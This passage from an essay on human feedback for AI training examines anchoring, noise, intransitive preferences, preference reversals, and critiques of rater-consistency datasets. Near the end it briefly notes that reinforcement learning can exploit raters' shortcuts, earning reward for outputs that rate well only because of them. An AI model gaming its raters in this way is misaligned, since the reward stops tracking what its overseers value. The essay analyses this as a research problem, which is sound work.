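| 10, 20, 30, **50**, 90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 62.5 |
| 10, **50**, 70, 80, 90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 37.5 |
| 10, 20, 30, **50**, 60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 77.5 |

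The first two sets have the same best and worst answers, but the rating drops by 25 points in the second because the answers in between are stronger. In the third set, the best answer is weaker and the rating goes up.

Within any one set, both proportions rise with quality, so the rater still puts the answers in the right order. The gaps between scores are less reliable, since the answer worth 50 scores 37.5 points below the answer worth 90 in the first set and 62.5 points below it in the second. Across sets, even the order of scores can be misleading. In the second set, the answer worth 70 gets 62.5, the same score the answer worth 50 gets in the first, so a reward model trained on both sets would learn that the two are equally good. The theory would also explain why, as Christiano noted, an essay that seems impressive from a weak system seems poor from a strong one.

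The theory began with ratings of simple physical stimuli, but it has had some success elsewhere. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) applied it to social judgments, using people's evaluations of hypothetical students based on their exam scores. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* compared it with rival theories of salary satisfaction and found that only this theory gave a consistent account of all the results. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, changing how often blue items appeared changed which colors people called blue. A rival theory, in which people keep shifting the boundary between categories, could also predict this effect.

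That last study also found that context changed how similar the items seemed to people who were not naming categories, so context may affect perception as well as the choice of a number. It can even change the order of people's preferences. In *Preference and the Contextual Basis of Ideals in Judgment and Choice*, Wedell and Pettibone (1999) found, using drawings of faces, that people's idea of the most pleasant face moved toward the average of those they had seen.

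### Arbitrary numbers in an orderly pattern

The answers in the table had a true quality, but people may have no definite value in mind for a product until someone asks. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a bottle of wine. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they gave the most they would pay for it, knowing that either answer might lead to a real sale.

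The digits had nothing to do with the keyboard's value, but they acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates toward itself. Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth $16. Although the amounts varied widely, more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

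Anchors also shifted prices when people knew well what they were pricing. In a second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would need to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those first asked about a payment of 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents. The gap did not close over nine rounds, although by then both groups knew the noise very well. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, and the ratios between their prices for different durations were about the same, so the anchor had in effect multiplied every price by the same factor.

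A third experiment used longer noises and higher payments. Participants who heard about the shortest noise first later asked $5.56 for five minutes. Those who started with the longest asked $5.16 for ten minutes, then $3.65 for five. Prices were consistent within each group, but the first group asked more for five minutes of noise than the second asked for ten. When the same people ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, neither the anchor nor the order of the questions made any difference.

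Ariely and colleagues conclude that the first answer is largely arbitrary and that later answers have to fit it. In another experiment, people heard three noises with a different anchor for each, and the first anchor still influenced the third price more than the most recent anchor did. Orderly scores are therefore weak evidence of a real scale behind them, because an overseer may keep scores consistent just by remembering earlier ones.

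When groups of six to eight people bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening, the bids within each group converged, but groups with a high anchor still bid far more than groups with a low one. Raters who discuss their scores may likewise come to agree on a standard that none of them has a good reason for.

Earlier studies had already found similar anchor effects on the value of lotteries and public goods. The size of the effect is less certain, because this paper's experiments had between 44 and 132 participants each, nearly all of them at one university, and a social security number is a much blunter influence than anything an overseer normally meets. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by the same researchers, asks whether people even reliably know if an experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

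### A scale with no reference point

American juries sometimes award punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. Jurors must turn their disapproval into dollars, on a scale with no upper limit and no agreed meaning for any point on it. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports an experiment on how well people do this. The experiment had 899 participants, all eligible for jury service, according to a less technical account, *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997).

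Sunstein and colleagues found that people who read about injuries from faulty products largely agreed, on a scale from 0 to 6, about how outrageous the company's conduct was and how severely it deserved punishment. Men and women, rich and poor, and people of different races and ages ranked the cases similarly. But the dollar awards for the same cases were erratic, even after the researchers pooled individual answers into simulated juries. Kahneman and colleagues regard this inconsistency as typical of judgments on scales without an upper limit.

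Jurors who share the same outrage can still produce erratic awards if each multiplies the severity of a case by a personal conversion rate. Suppose one juror uses $50,000 per point and another uses $5 million. For cases of severity 2 and 4, the first awards $100,000 and $200,000, and the second awards $10 million and $20 million. Both think the worse case is twice as bad. But if the second juror hears the milder case and the first hears the worse one, the milder case costs the company 50 times as much. The anchors for the unpleasant noise worked in much the same way, changing the conversion rate but not the ratios.

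In this model, the logarithm of an award is the logarithm of the severity plus a constant for each juror, so disagreement between jurors is much easier to handle. The model also helps explain a dispute over real awards. Eisenberg and colleagues analyzed verdicts and argued that critics had exaggerated their unpredictability, because the facts of a case predict the logarithm of the award rather well. Sunstein and colleagues accept this finding but reply that companies have to pay in dollars. An agent that learns from raw scores has the same problem, since a few raters with high conversion rates can dominate the average.

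A scale from 0 to 6 avoids the worst of this because people can judge cases against its ends. But people who saw only one case tended to place it near the middle of the scale, so they made fewer distinctions than people who saw several. Even on the outrage scale, participants agreed more about the ranking of cases than about the numbers. Among other reforms, Sunstein and colleagues suggest having jurors rank a new case among a fixed set of examples and using a formula to convert the rank into dollars.

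Exxon paid for the experiment, though Sunstein and colleagues state that the company bears no responsibility for the conclusions. They also caution that the agreement may not extend beyond product cases, for example to racial discrimination. Kahneman and colleagues later studied the effect of deliberation, which real jurors engage in, using more than 500 mock juries and over 3,000 people. They found that it worsened the inconsistency, making large awards much larger and small ones smaller still. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the book that came out of this research, Feigenson counts about twenty experiments on mock jurors and juries.

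### Which errors cancel when one person compares

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation between judgments, even where one person leans the same way every time, and divide it into three parts. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, illustrates each. Level noise is a difference in people's averages, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another for bank robbery. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when insurance underwriters price the same policy differently. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

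Together, the three kinds of noise can be very large. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating reflects their performance, and he attributed the rest to this noise.

In the following made-up example, three raters score two answers:

| Rater | Answer A | Answer B | Rater's average | Level | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 82 | 68 | 75 | +10 | 14 |
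| Ben | 64 | 66 | 65 | 0 | −2 |
| Cara | 64 | 46 | 55 | −10 | 18 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 65 | | 10 |

Ann is 10 points more generous than average, and Cara is 10 points stricter than average. If Cara scores A and Ann scores B, B wins by 68 to 64, although both prefer A by at least 14 points. When the same rater scores both answers, her generosity or strictness shifts both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

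Subtracting one of Ben's scores from the other doesn't remove pattern noise, because his taste still affects the difference. With each rater's overall level removed, the three raters give A scores of 72, 64 and 74. Ben's 64 is 6 points below the group's average for A, and his score for B is 6 points above the group's average for B. Together, these deviations shift the difference by 12 points, turning an average lead of 10 for A into a lead of 2 for B in Ben's scores.

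Occasion noise partly cancels when a rater scores both answers on the same day. Suppose Ann is in a bad mood on Friday and takes 5 points off everything. If she scores both answers that day, A still leads by 14. If she scores A on Monday and B on Friday, the lead grows to 19, and if she reverses the days, it shrinks to 9. A lapse that affects only one answer, such as skimming B, still affects the difference even if she scores both in one sitting.

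The table alone can't show whether Ben has a lasting preference for B or was careless once. That would take a second set of scores from Ben. With only one score in each cell, we can separate only level noise from pattern noise, the simpler division that Wirfs-Brock (2021) gives in *Noisy Decisions*.

This division explains where the correlation ρ between two errors comes from. One rater's scores share the same level noise, along with the effect of any mood that lasts through the sitting. A typical error of 15 points might combine 12 points of level noise with 9 points of pattern noise (144 + 81 = 225). If a rater's pattern errors on different answers are unrelated, ρ is 144/225, or 0.64, when one person scores both answers, and 0 when two different people do. By the standard used earlier, having one person score both answers reduces the number of ratings needed to detect a 1-point gap from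 about 3,500 of each answer to about 1,300 pairs. Each pair would have to come from a different rater, because one rater such as Ben would bring the same taste to every pair.

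## Can people at least put outcomes in a consistent order?

Since strict and generous raters can still agree about which answer is better, a designer might give up on the numbers and try to keep the order. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what a person's preferences must be like for a utility function to represent them. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models from human feedback, describes their theorem as the result that justifies fitting a single reward to people's choices. It rests on four axioms, which apply to outcomes and also to gambles over outcomes:

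| Axiom | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good | Every pair has an answer |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | The answers form a single ranking |
| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | B gets a definite place between A and C |
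| Independence | Mixing the same third option into two gambles, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | A gamble is worth the average of its outcomes |

Completeness and transitivity put outcomes in order, which is all that ordinal feedback needs. Adding the other two axioms lets us measure how much each outcome is worth. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, the value of B is the chance of A at which the person is indifferent between getting B and taking a gamble between A and C. A chance of 90 percent makes B worth 0.9, and a chance of 10 percent makes it worth 0.1. These are the scores 10, 9, 0 and 10, 1, 0 from the beginning, divided by ten.

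Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms hold for people who judge AI outputs, because their preferences drift, depend on framing, and can become intransitive when the options are complex. The experimental evidence on transitivity is more mixed.

### How a few errors spoil a ranking

Suppose an overseer has a consistent order in mind, A above B above C, but gets each comparison wrong 20 percent of the time, independently. The judgments form a cycle if the overseer gets only A against C wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, or gets only A against C right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The total probability of a cycle is 0.16.

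Ten items contain 120 triples, so the overseer should expect about 19 cycles. The chance that all 45 comparisons fit some ranking, even a wrong one, is about 1 in 1,900. To expect fewer than one cycle, the overseer would need an error rate below 0.85 percent.

Real errors produce fewer cycles than this, because people seldom confuse the best item with the worst. If the ten items are evenly spaced in quality and the overseer misjudges neighbors 20 percent of the time, Thurstone's model gives an error rate of 5 percent for items two places apart and 0.6 percent for items three places apart. The expected number of cycles then falls from 19 to about 0.8. So the number of cycles depends as much on how close the items are in quality as on how careful the overseer is.

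Counting cycles is also a crude way to measure how far someone's answers are from a consistent order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a person who ranks 102 items perfectly except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart, but 100 if they are the first and last.

### Choices that go round in a circle

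Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce preference cycles that carelessness could not explain. He began with a rule that looks sensible. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are slightly unreliable, so if two applicants' IQs differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose X has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Y has 123 and four years, and Z has 126 and two years. X beats Y and Y beats Z on experience, but Z beats X on intelligence.

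To test whether people choose like this, Tversky used five gambles on a spinner. Across the five, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in 25-cent steps, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the chance only as a black slice of a disc, so small differences were easy to disregard. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first answers suggested such a rule. Each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions.

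One student took the larger prize in 75 to 85 percent of choices between neighboring gambles, but took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 percent of the time. Tversky counted someone as preferring A to B if they chose A more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight students had cyclic preferences. All the violations were in the direction he had predicted, whereas random errors should have produced violations in both directions. In interviews, the students said they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

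In a second experiment, 15 students, selected from 36, chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. About 31 percent of the triples of applicants formed cycles, compared with the 20 percent that Tversky expected from transitive preferences reported with error. When he showed one student the cycles, the student replied, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

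An overseer can produce cycles without ignoring anything. Tversky proved that when people compare options one feature at a time, on three or more features, and add up the advantages, their choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage counts in proportion to its size. Suppose three answers have these marks for accuracy, clarity and completeness: (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3). An overseer who finds large differences especially striking counts a 2-point lead as 4 and a 1-point lead as 1. The first answer then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by 4 to 2. If leads counted in proportion to their size, all three answers would tie.

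The cycles Tversky found depended on the spacing of the gambles, and he did not claim that preferences are intransitive in general. Among 36 other students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he made the steps in probability larger.

### People who change their minds

Regenwetter and colleagues think that Tversky's standard can make an orderly person look inconsistent. They describe an adviser who lets a student suggest two meeting places and then picks one. Over many weeks she chooses the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her preferences form a strict ranking on any one day, but her combined choices over all three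 days form a cycle.

They therefore test a weaker claim, that a person has some transitive ranking at every moment but that the ranking may change. This still restricts the data. Whenever someone ranks A above B and B above C, they must also rank A above C, so

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

The adviser only just satisfies this, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 is 1/3. To satisfy it, someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time must choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. If they do so only 70 percent of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain their choices, even though their majority choices still form a consistent order.

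Tversky's student chose the first gamble over the third 70 percent of the time and the third over the fifth 60 percent of the time. At those rates, the limits require the student to choose the first over the fifth at least 30 percent of the time, but the student did so only 15 percent of the time. With 20 choices per pair, though, chance alone could easily produce deviations this large (*p* = 0.34). Only one of the eight students broke the limits by a statistically significant margin. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles and two new sets of gambles. Two of the resulting 54 sets of choices, both from the same student, broke the limits significantly.

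The question is still open. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, a published comment, Michael Birnbaum disputes the method and compares it with a rival approach. But he has also failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern in his own experiments, which *Risky decision making* (2016) counts among several failed replications. Ranyard and Taylor, however, report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that across six replications many individuals did produce majority cycles of the predictable kind. This does not refute Regenwetter and colleagues, because a mixture of rankings allows majority cycles. But the mixture doesn't explain why the cycles should run in the direction that Tversky's rule predicts.

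Who is right matters less than it seems to someone who needs a reward, because no set of scores fits the adviser's choices even though she is perfectly rational. By symmetry, the Bradley-Terry model fits them best by giving all three places the same score, which means predicting a 50% chance for each option in every comparison. A record of where she was teaching would solve the problem, but comparison data sets rarely include whatever changed the overseer's mind.

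### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on another

In those experiments, people answered only one kind of question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people both to choose between two bets and to set a price on each. A typical pair had a safe bet, with a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic suspected that people choose by the odds but set prices by the size of the prize.

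In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 73 percent put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 83 percent never showed it. Indifference doesn't explain why prices contradicted choices. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their ratings for safe bets averaged 3.10 when their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

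Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether slips could explain the reversals. They assumed that each student had a single true preference across both tasks but sometimes reported the opposite, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. No values of these rates fitted the results. The closest fit implied that both kinds of reversal would be equally common, but in 42.5 percent of all answers students chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot, while in only 3.1 percent they did the opposite.

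A third experiment used real money and only 14 students. Each answered every question three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six still priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then tried to talk 11 of them out of it. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, and three did so only after seeing how a trader could make money from them by selling them the long shot at their own high price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, and buying that back for less. Two insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

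In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) tried to eliminate the effect. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) recounts that they designed their experiments to address 13 possible flaws in earlier ones, including that participants might have behaved oddly because psychologists were running the study. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the experiments. The reversals persisted, though later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

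A reversal can come from an intransitive preference or from a mismatch between how people choose and how they set prices. For example, someone who asks $6 for the long shot may choose $6 in cash over the bet. That person set the price too high, and their choices may be perfectly consistent. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated the two explanations in *The causes of preference reversal*. According to Slovic, only 10 percent of the reversals were intransitive. In the other 90 percent, choosing and pricing gave different answers, and overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals.

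Tversky and colleagues explain the overpricing by compatibility, meaning that a feature carries more weight when it comes in the same units as the answer. A prize in dollars is easier to translate into a price in dollars than a probability is. When the prizes were things like dinners and movie passes, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. The effect also occurs without gambles. When asked to choose, 74 percent of people took $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75 percent put a higher price on the later payment.

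If compatibility affects scores as it affects prices, an overseer who scores AI outputs out of 100 might give too much weight to anything that already comes as a number, such as the share of tests that a program passes. But scoring is different from naming a price, and early studies found that people's ratings of how attractive a bet was followed the odds, as their choices did.

### Asking for the same number in different ways

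Using the continuity axiom to measure utility means asking people at what point a gamble and a sure thing become equally good. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, point out that there are four ways to ask. The gamble pays a gain G with probability *p* and otherwise a lower amount L, and the alternative is a sure amount S. The analyst fixes three of these quantities and lets the person adjust the fourth until

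U(S) = *p*U(G) + (1 − *p*)U(L)

In theory it doesn't matter whether the person adjusts the sure amount or the probability. Suppose someone says that a sure $40 is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. With U(0) = 0 and U(100) = 1, this makes U(40) = 0.5. If the analyst instead asks what chance of $100 would be as good as a sure $40, the answer should be 50 percent. If the person says 65 percent, the same $40 now has a utility of 0.65.

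Hershey and colleagues looked at 28 utility curves from earlier studies and sorted them by method. The usual methods ask either for the sure amount (certainty equivalence) or for the probability (probability equivalence). A curve that bends downward means that the person avoids risk, and one that bends upward means that the person seeks it:

| Method | Curves for results below a target | Curves for results above it |
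|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 16 of 17 show risk-seeking | 13 of 17 show risk avoidance |
| Probability equivalence | 9 of 11 show risk avoidance | 8 of 11 show risk-seeking |

So the shapes are opposite. The studies used different people, which could explain some of this, but the published version of the paper, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), includes experiments in which the method again affected the answers. Certainty equivalence generally led to more risk-seeking answers. The answers also changed with the sizes of the probabilities and amounts, with the framing of the choice, and with whether people were taking on a risk or passing it to someone else. A designer can't easily correct for these effects by subtracting a fixed bias. *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989), a follow-up on the same two methods, found that the size and direction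 of the bias depended on the gamble, and that an explicit anchor could change both.

### Reported preferences and constructed ones

These results may mean that people have stable preferences but report them with error. Thurstone's model assumes this, and so does the model of slips that Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected. Slovic argues instead that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question makes prominent.

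To tell whether people have stable preferences or construct them when asked, researchers have to vary the question. If preferences are stable, a person's answers to the same question should scatter around one value, and different methods should lead to the same ranking once the errors average out. If people construct their preferences, their answers to the same question may be just as steady, because it brings the same considerations to mind each time, but the answers should shift in a consistent direction when the method changes. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error*, a study of preferences among air pollution policies, found that direct assessments of outcomes were quite stable over two weeks, which is consistent with both views.

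The first experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic is more informative because it varied the method of answering. The students chose the safe bet 51 percent of the time but priced the long shot higher 88 percent of the time, and a larger sample would not close that gap. A defender of stable preferences could reply that choice reveals the true preference and pricing adds a bias, or that people learn what they want once mistakes cost them money, as in the markets where reversals disappeared. Slovic could answer that those markets taught people a consistent habit. Collins and James (2015) take a position in between, attributing reversals to both the method of answering and some randomness in choice.

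The evidence that people construct preferences also comes largely from bets that the experimenters matched to be about equally good on average. Hardly anyone needs to construct a preference between a correct answer and gibberish. People may well have stable preferences about familiar things that differ greatly, and construct the rest when asked.

If the overseer's preferences are stable, there is a true reward for the ratings to approach. "Error" is the distance between the ratings and that reward, and better methods and more data can reduce it. If the overseer instead constructs preferences when asked, there may be no true reward until the designer decides how to ask. Training one agent on the overseer's choices and another on the prices the overseer names would then produce two different agents, and neither would be the one that had learned the overseer's values correctly. The designer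 would have to justify one procedure on other grounds, such as the overseer still accepting its results after seeing the alternatives.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that if a person chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts, it is often reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. But the percentage alone doesn't show whether the person weighs real considerations differently each time, has no view, or gives answers that depend on the wording or order of the options.

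Tversky did not think that people with cyclic preferences were necessarily irrational. Weighing every feature of a complicated option takes effort, and a shortcut may come close to the right answer in most cases. He added that anyone who uses such a shortcut assumes that the world isn't designed to exploit it, as his experiments were. Reinforcement learning can exploit raters' shortcuts without anybody intending it, since the agent also earns reward for outputs that rate highly only because of the shortcut.

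## How consistent are the people who judge AI outputs?

Experiments with tones, bets and invented job applicants suggest what kinds of error to expect, but not how large the errors are when someone judges a chatbot's answer. Measuring that requires having the same person judge the same answer twice, and few data sets include such repeats. Studies more often report agreement between different people. *MindTailor* (2026) recounts that Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that two people judging the same pair of answers agreed about 63 percent of the time, or 81 percent excluding ties.

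Agreement rates between judges reflect both differences in taste and each judge's own inconsistency, so a low rate doesn't prove that their tastes differ. Suppose two people prefer the same one of two answers, and each picks it 80 percent of the time. They will agree with each other in only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases, and each will agree with their own earlier choice equally often.

### Similar prompts, different scores

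Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing data sets for people who contradicted themselves. One was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the person scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people would not anchor on earlier scores. The conversation then continued with the best-rated model, which gave two answers to each new message.

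In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The example given for 0 was a question about the weather, and the example for 100 was a request for help with trafficking children. Li and colleagues aimed to have nearly two thirds of the requests fall in the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree.

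Ghafouri and colleagues used text embeddings, lists of numbers that a program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They picked out pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points:

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
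| Median person's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Similar embeddings don't guarantee that two prompts deserve the same score. The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered just three of those pairs equivalent, and in the other four they expected one prompt to seem more harmful. In one of these four, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations come from people who, as a good rater should, gave the prompt they were expected to find worse a rating more than 15 points higher.

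The PRISM count has a similar problem. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but only 65 of those pairs also had identical answers. In the rest, the scores were for answers that differed at least slightly.

It is also odd that the median person in PRISM was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of pairs when the rate over all pairs was 19.9 percent. A few people with many consistent pairs could lower the overall rate, but the median very probably comes from a much larger pool described in the appendix, which has 43,933 pairs, 54.9 percent of them inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also mention there that, in earlier drafts, 26.55 percent of PRISM's raters had at least one inconsistent pair. If that share refers to the 683 pairs, most raters had none, and the median for those pairs would be zero.

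This larger pool is close in size to the 42,306 pairs that Kirk and colleagues get by matching different models' answers to the same opening prompt. If the two sets largely overlap, someone who gave a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 counts as inconsistent. The evidence doesn't support Ghafouri and colleagues' conclusion that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs. Even the 19.9 percent includes some score differences that may reflect real differences in the answers' quality.

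### Identical answers

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

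These cases were included only if the scores differed by at least 15 points, so they show that large contradictions happen, but not how often. Kirk and colleagues had made a check without that condition, using 44 cases in which a person's prompt had received two or more identical answers, usually from closely related models. Most people gave the identical answers nearly identical scores. The median difference was 1 point, the average was 5.8 points, and three quarters of the differences were 6.25 points or less. When different people scored the same answer to the same prompt, their scores were much further apart, by 35.4 points on average.

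That test is easy to pass, though, because the identical answers usually appeared on the same screen, where raters had to do little more than notice the match to give them equal scores. It provides almost no evidence about whether raters apply the same standard on Friday as on Monday.

The same doubt applies to the 44 contradictions, which Ghafouri and colleagues present as a test of consistency over time. After the opening message, PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side, and a model sometimes produces the same answer twice. Several of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation. In one, a person thanked the AI for some advice and gave its reply, which mentioned investing money, scores of 100 and 50. An exchange that specific is unlikely to have recurred word for word on another day. If both copies were on the screen together, the different scores look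 more like a slip than a change of mind. Several other examples include a score of exactly 50, which would make sense if the slider started in the middle and some people never moved it.

Ghafouri and colleagues assigned a cause to each of the 44 cases. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no opinion but answered anyway, and 14 to preferences the person constructed on the spot. Another four looked like confusion about the task, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the question. They thought the remaining case reflected a real but unsettled opinion.

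All 18 contradictions about greetings and other small talk went into the first group. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about that kind of content, so the criterion partly produced the pattern. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and that having no opinion can look exactly like having a very unstable one.

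### One request in two wordings

The three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms are better evidence, because each person rated both versions and nobody selected the cases for their differences. Overall, 16.7 percent of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points, but the pairs varied a great deal:

| What both versions ask about | Average rating, first version | Average rating, second version | Raters more than 30 points apart |
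|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The question about executives is obviously harmless, and few people contradicted themselves on it. Large contradictions were about as common for the app as for the reactor. For the app, they went in both directions and nearly canceled, so the averages were about a point apart. For the reactor, they mostly went in one direction. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0, and the group rated the first 15 points higher on average. Phrases such as "ignoring alarms" may have biased the raters, or the raters may have seen a real difference that Ghafouri and colleagues did not.

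For the four pairs that were not equivalent, the supposedly milder request scored more than 15 points above the worse one in 7.9 percent of ratings. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse, and seven pairs are too few to show how common such contradictions are.

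### When inconsistent raters are also lenient

In PluriHarms, less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings on average, so their inconsistency was not pure noise. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They then divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance of equally many ratings drawn at random from the same person. The more consistent half of the raters, those with lower ratios, rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average rating was −0.65.

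Averaging ratings does not remove a bias. Suppose the consistent half of the raters scores a request at 55 for harmfulness and the inconsistent half scores it 13.2 points lower. The average is 48.4, so with a cutoff of 50 the request counts as harmless. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not change this. A safety model trained on these labels would learn to be more permissive than the consistent raters are.

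Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6 percent of requests. They drew panels of five raters from the whole group, from the consistent half, and from the inconsistent half. Compared with panels from the whole group, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 requests with consistent raters and for 11 with inconsistent raters. The 18.6 percent seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. If so, filtering flips only 17 labels, or 11.3 percent. They also report that filtering moves the average rating by more than 13 points, but that is the difference between the averages of the two halves. Keeping only the consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. Flips are also more likely here than in an ordinary data set because so many of the requests are borderline.

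A more basic reason to doubt the ratio is that it doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same item. Suppose a strict rater scores five requests about privacy 85, 90, 95, 100 and 100, while a lenient rater scores the same five 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90. They never disagree about which request is worse. But the lenient rater's scores have about 18 times the variance, so if both raters' scores vary equally over the whole data set, the lenient rater will look far less consistent. The top of the scale limits how far apart a strict rater's scores can be, which could produce at least part of the correlation even if every rater is reliable.

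Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattentive raters don't explain all these inconsistencies, because they persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently, and because they depend on the content and wording of the prompts. Age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, and the ratios varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad raters. This is fair evidence against the idea that a few careless people cause the problem, but weaker evidence against the idea that everyone has lapses, because someone who passes an attention check can still skim the next answer.

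Other critics think richer statistical models could absorb the errors, for instance by giving each rater or item its own noise level. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that they blur an important distinction by treating non-opinions and constructed preferences as noise of different sizes. A score from someone with no opinion contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference contains some, as long as the wording stays the same. The researchers also argue that standard noise models deal poorly with errors that lean toward leniency. A model could adjust for each rater's leniency, but no one could tell from the ratings alone whether the lenient or the strict raters had the right standard.

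### The same comparison three days later

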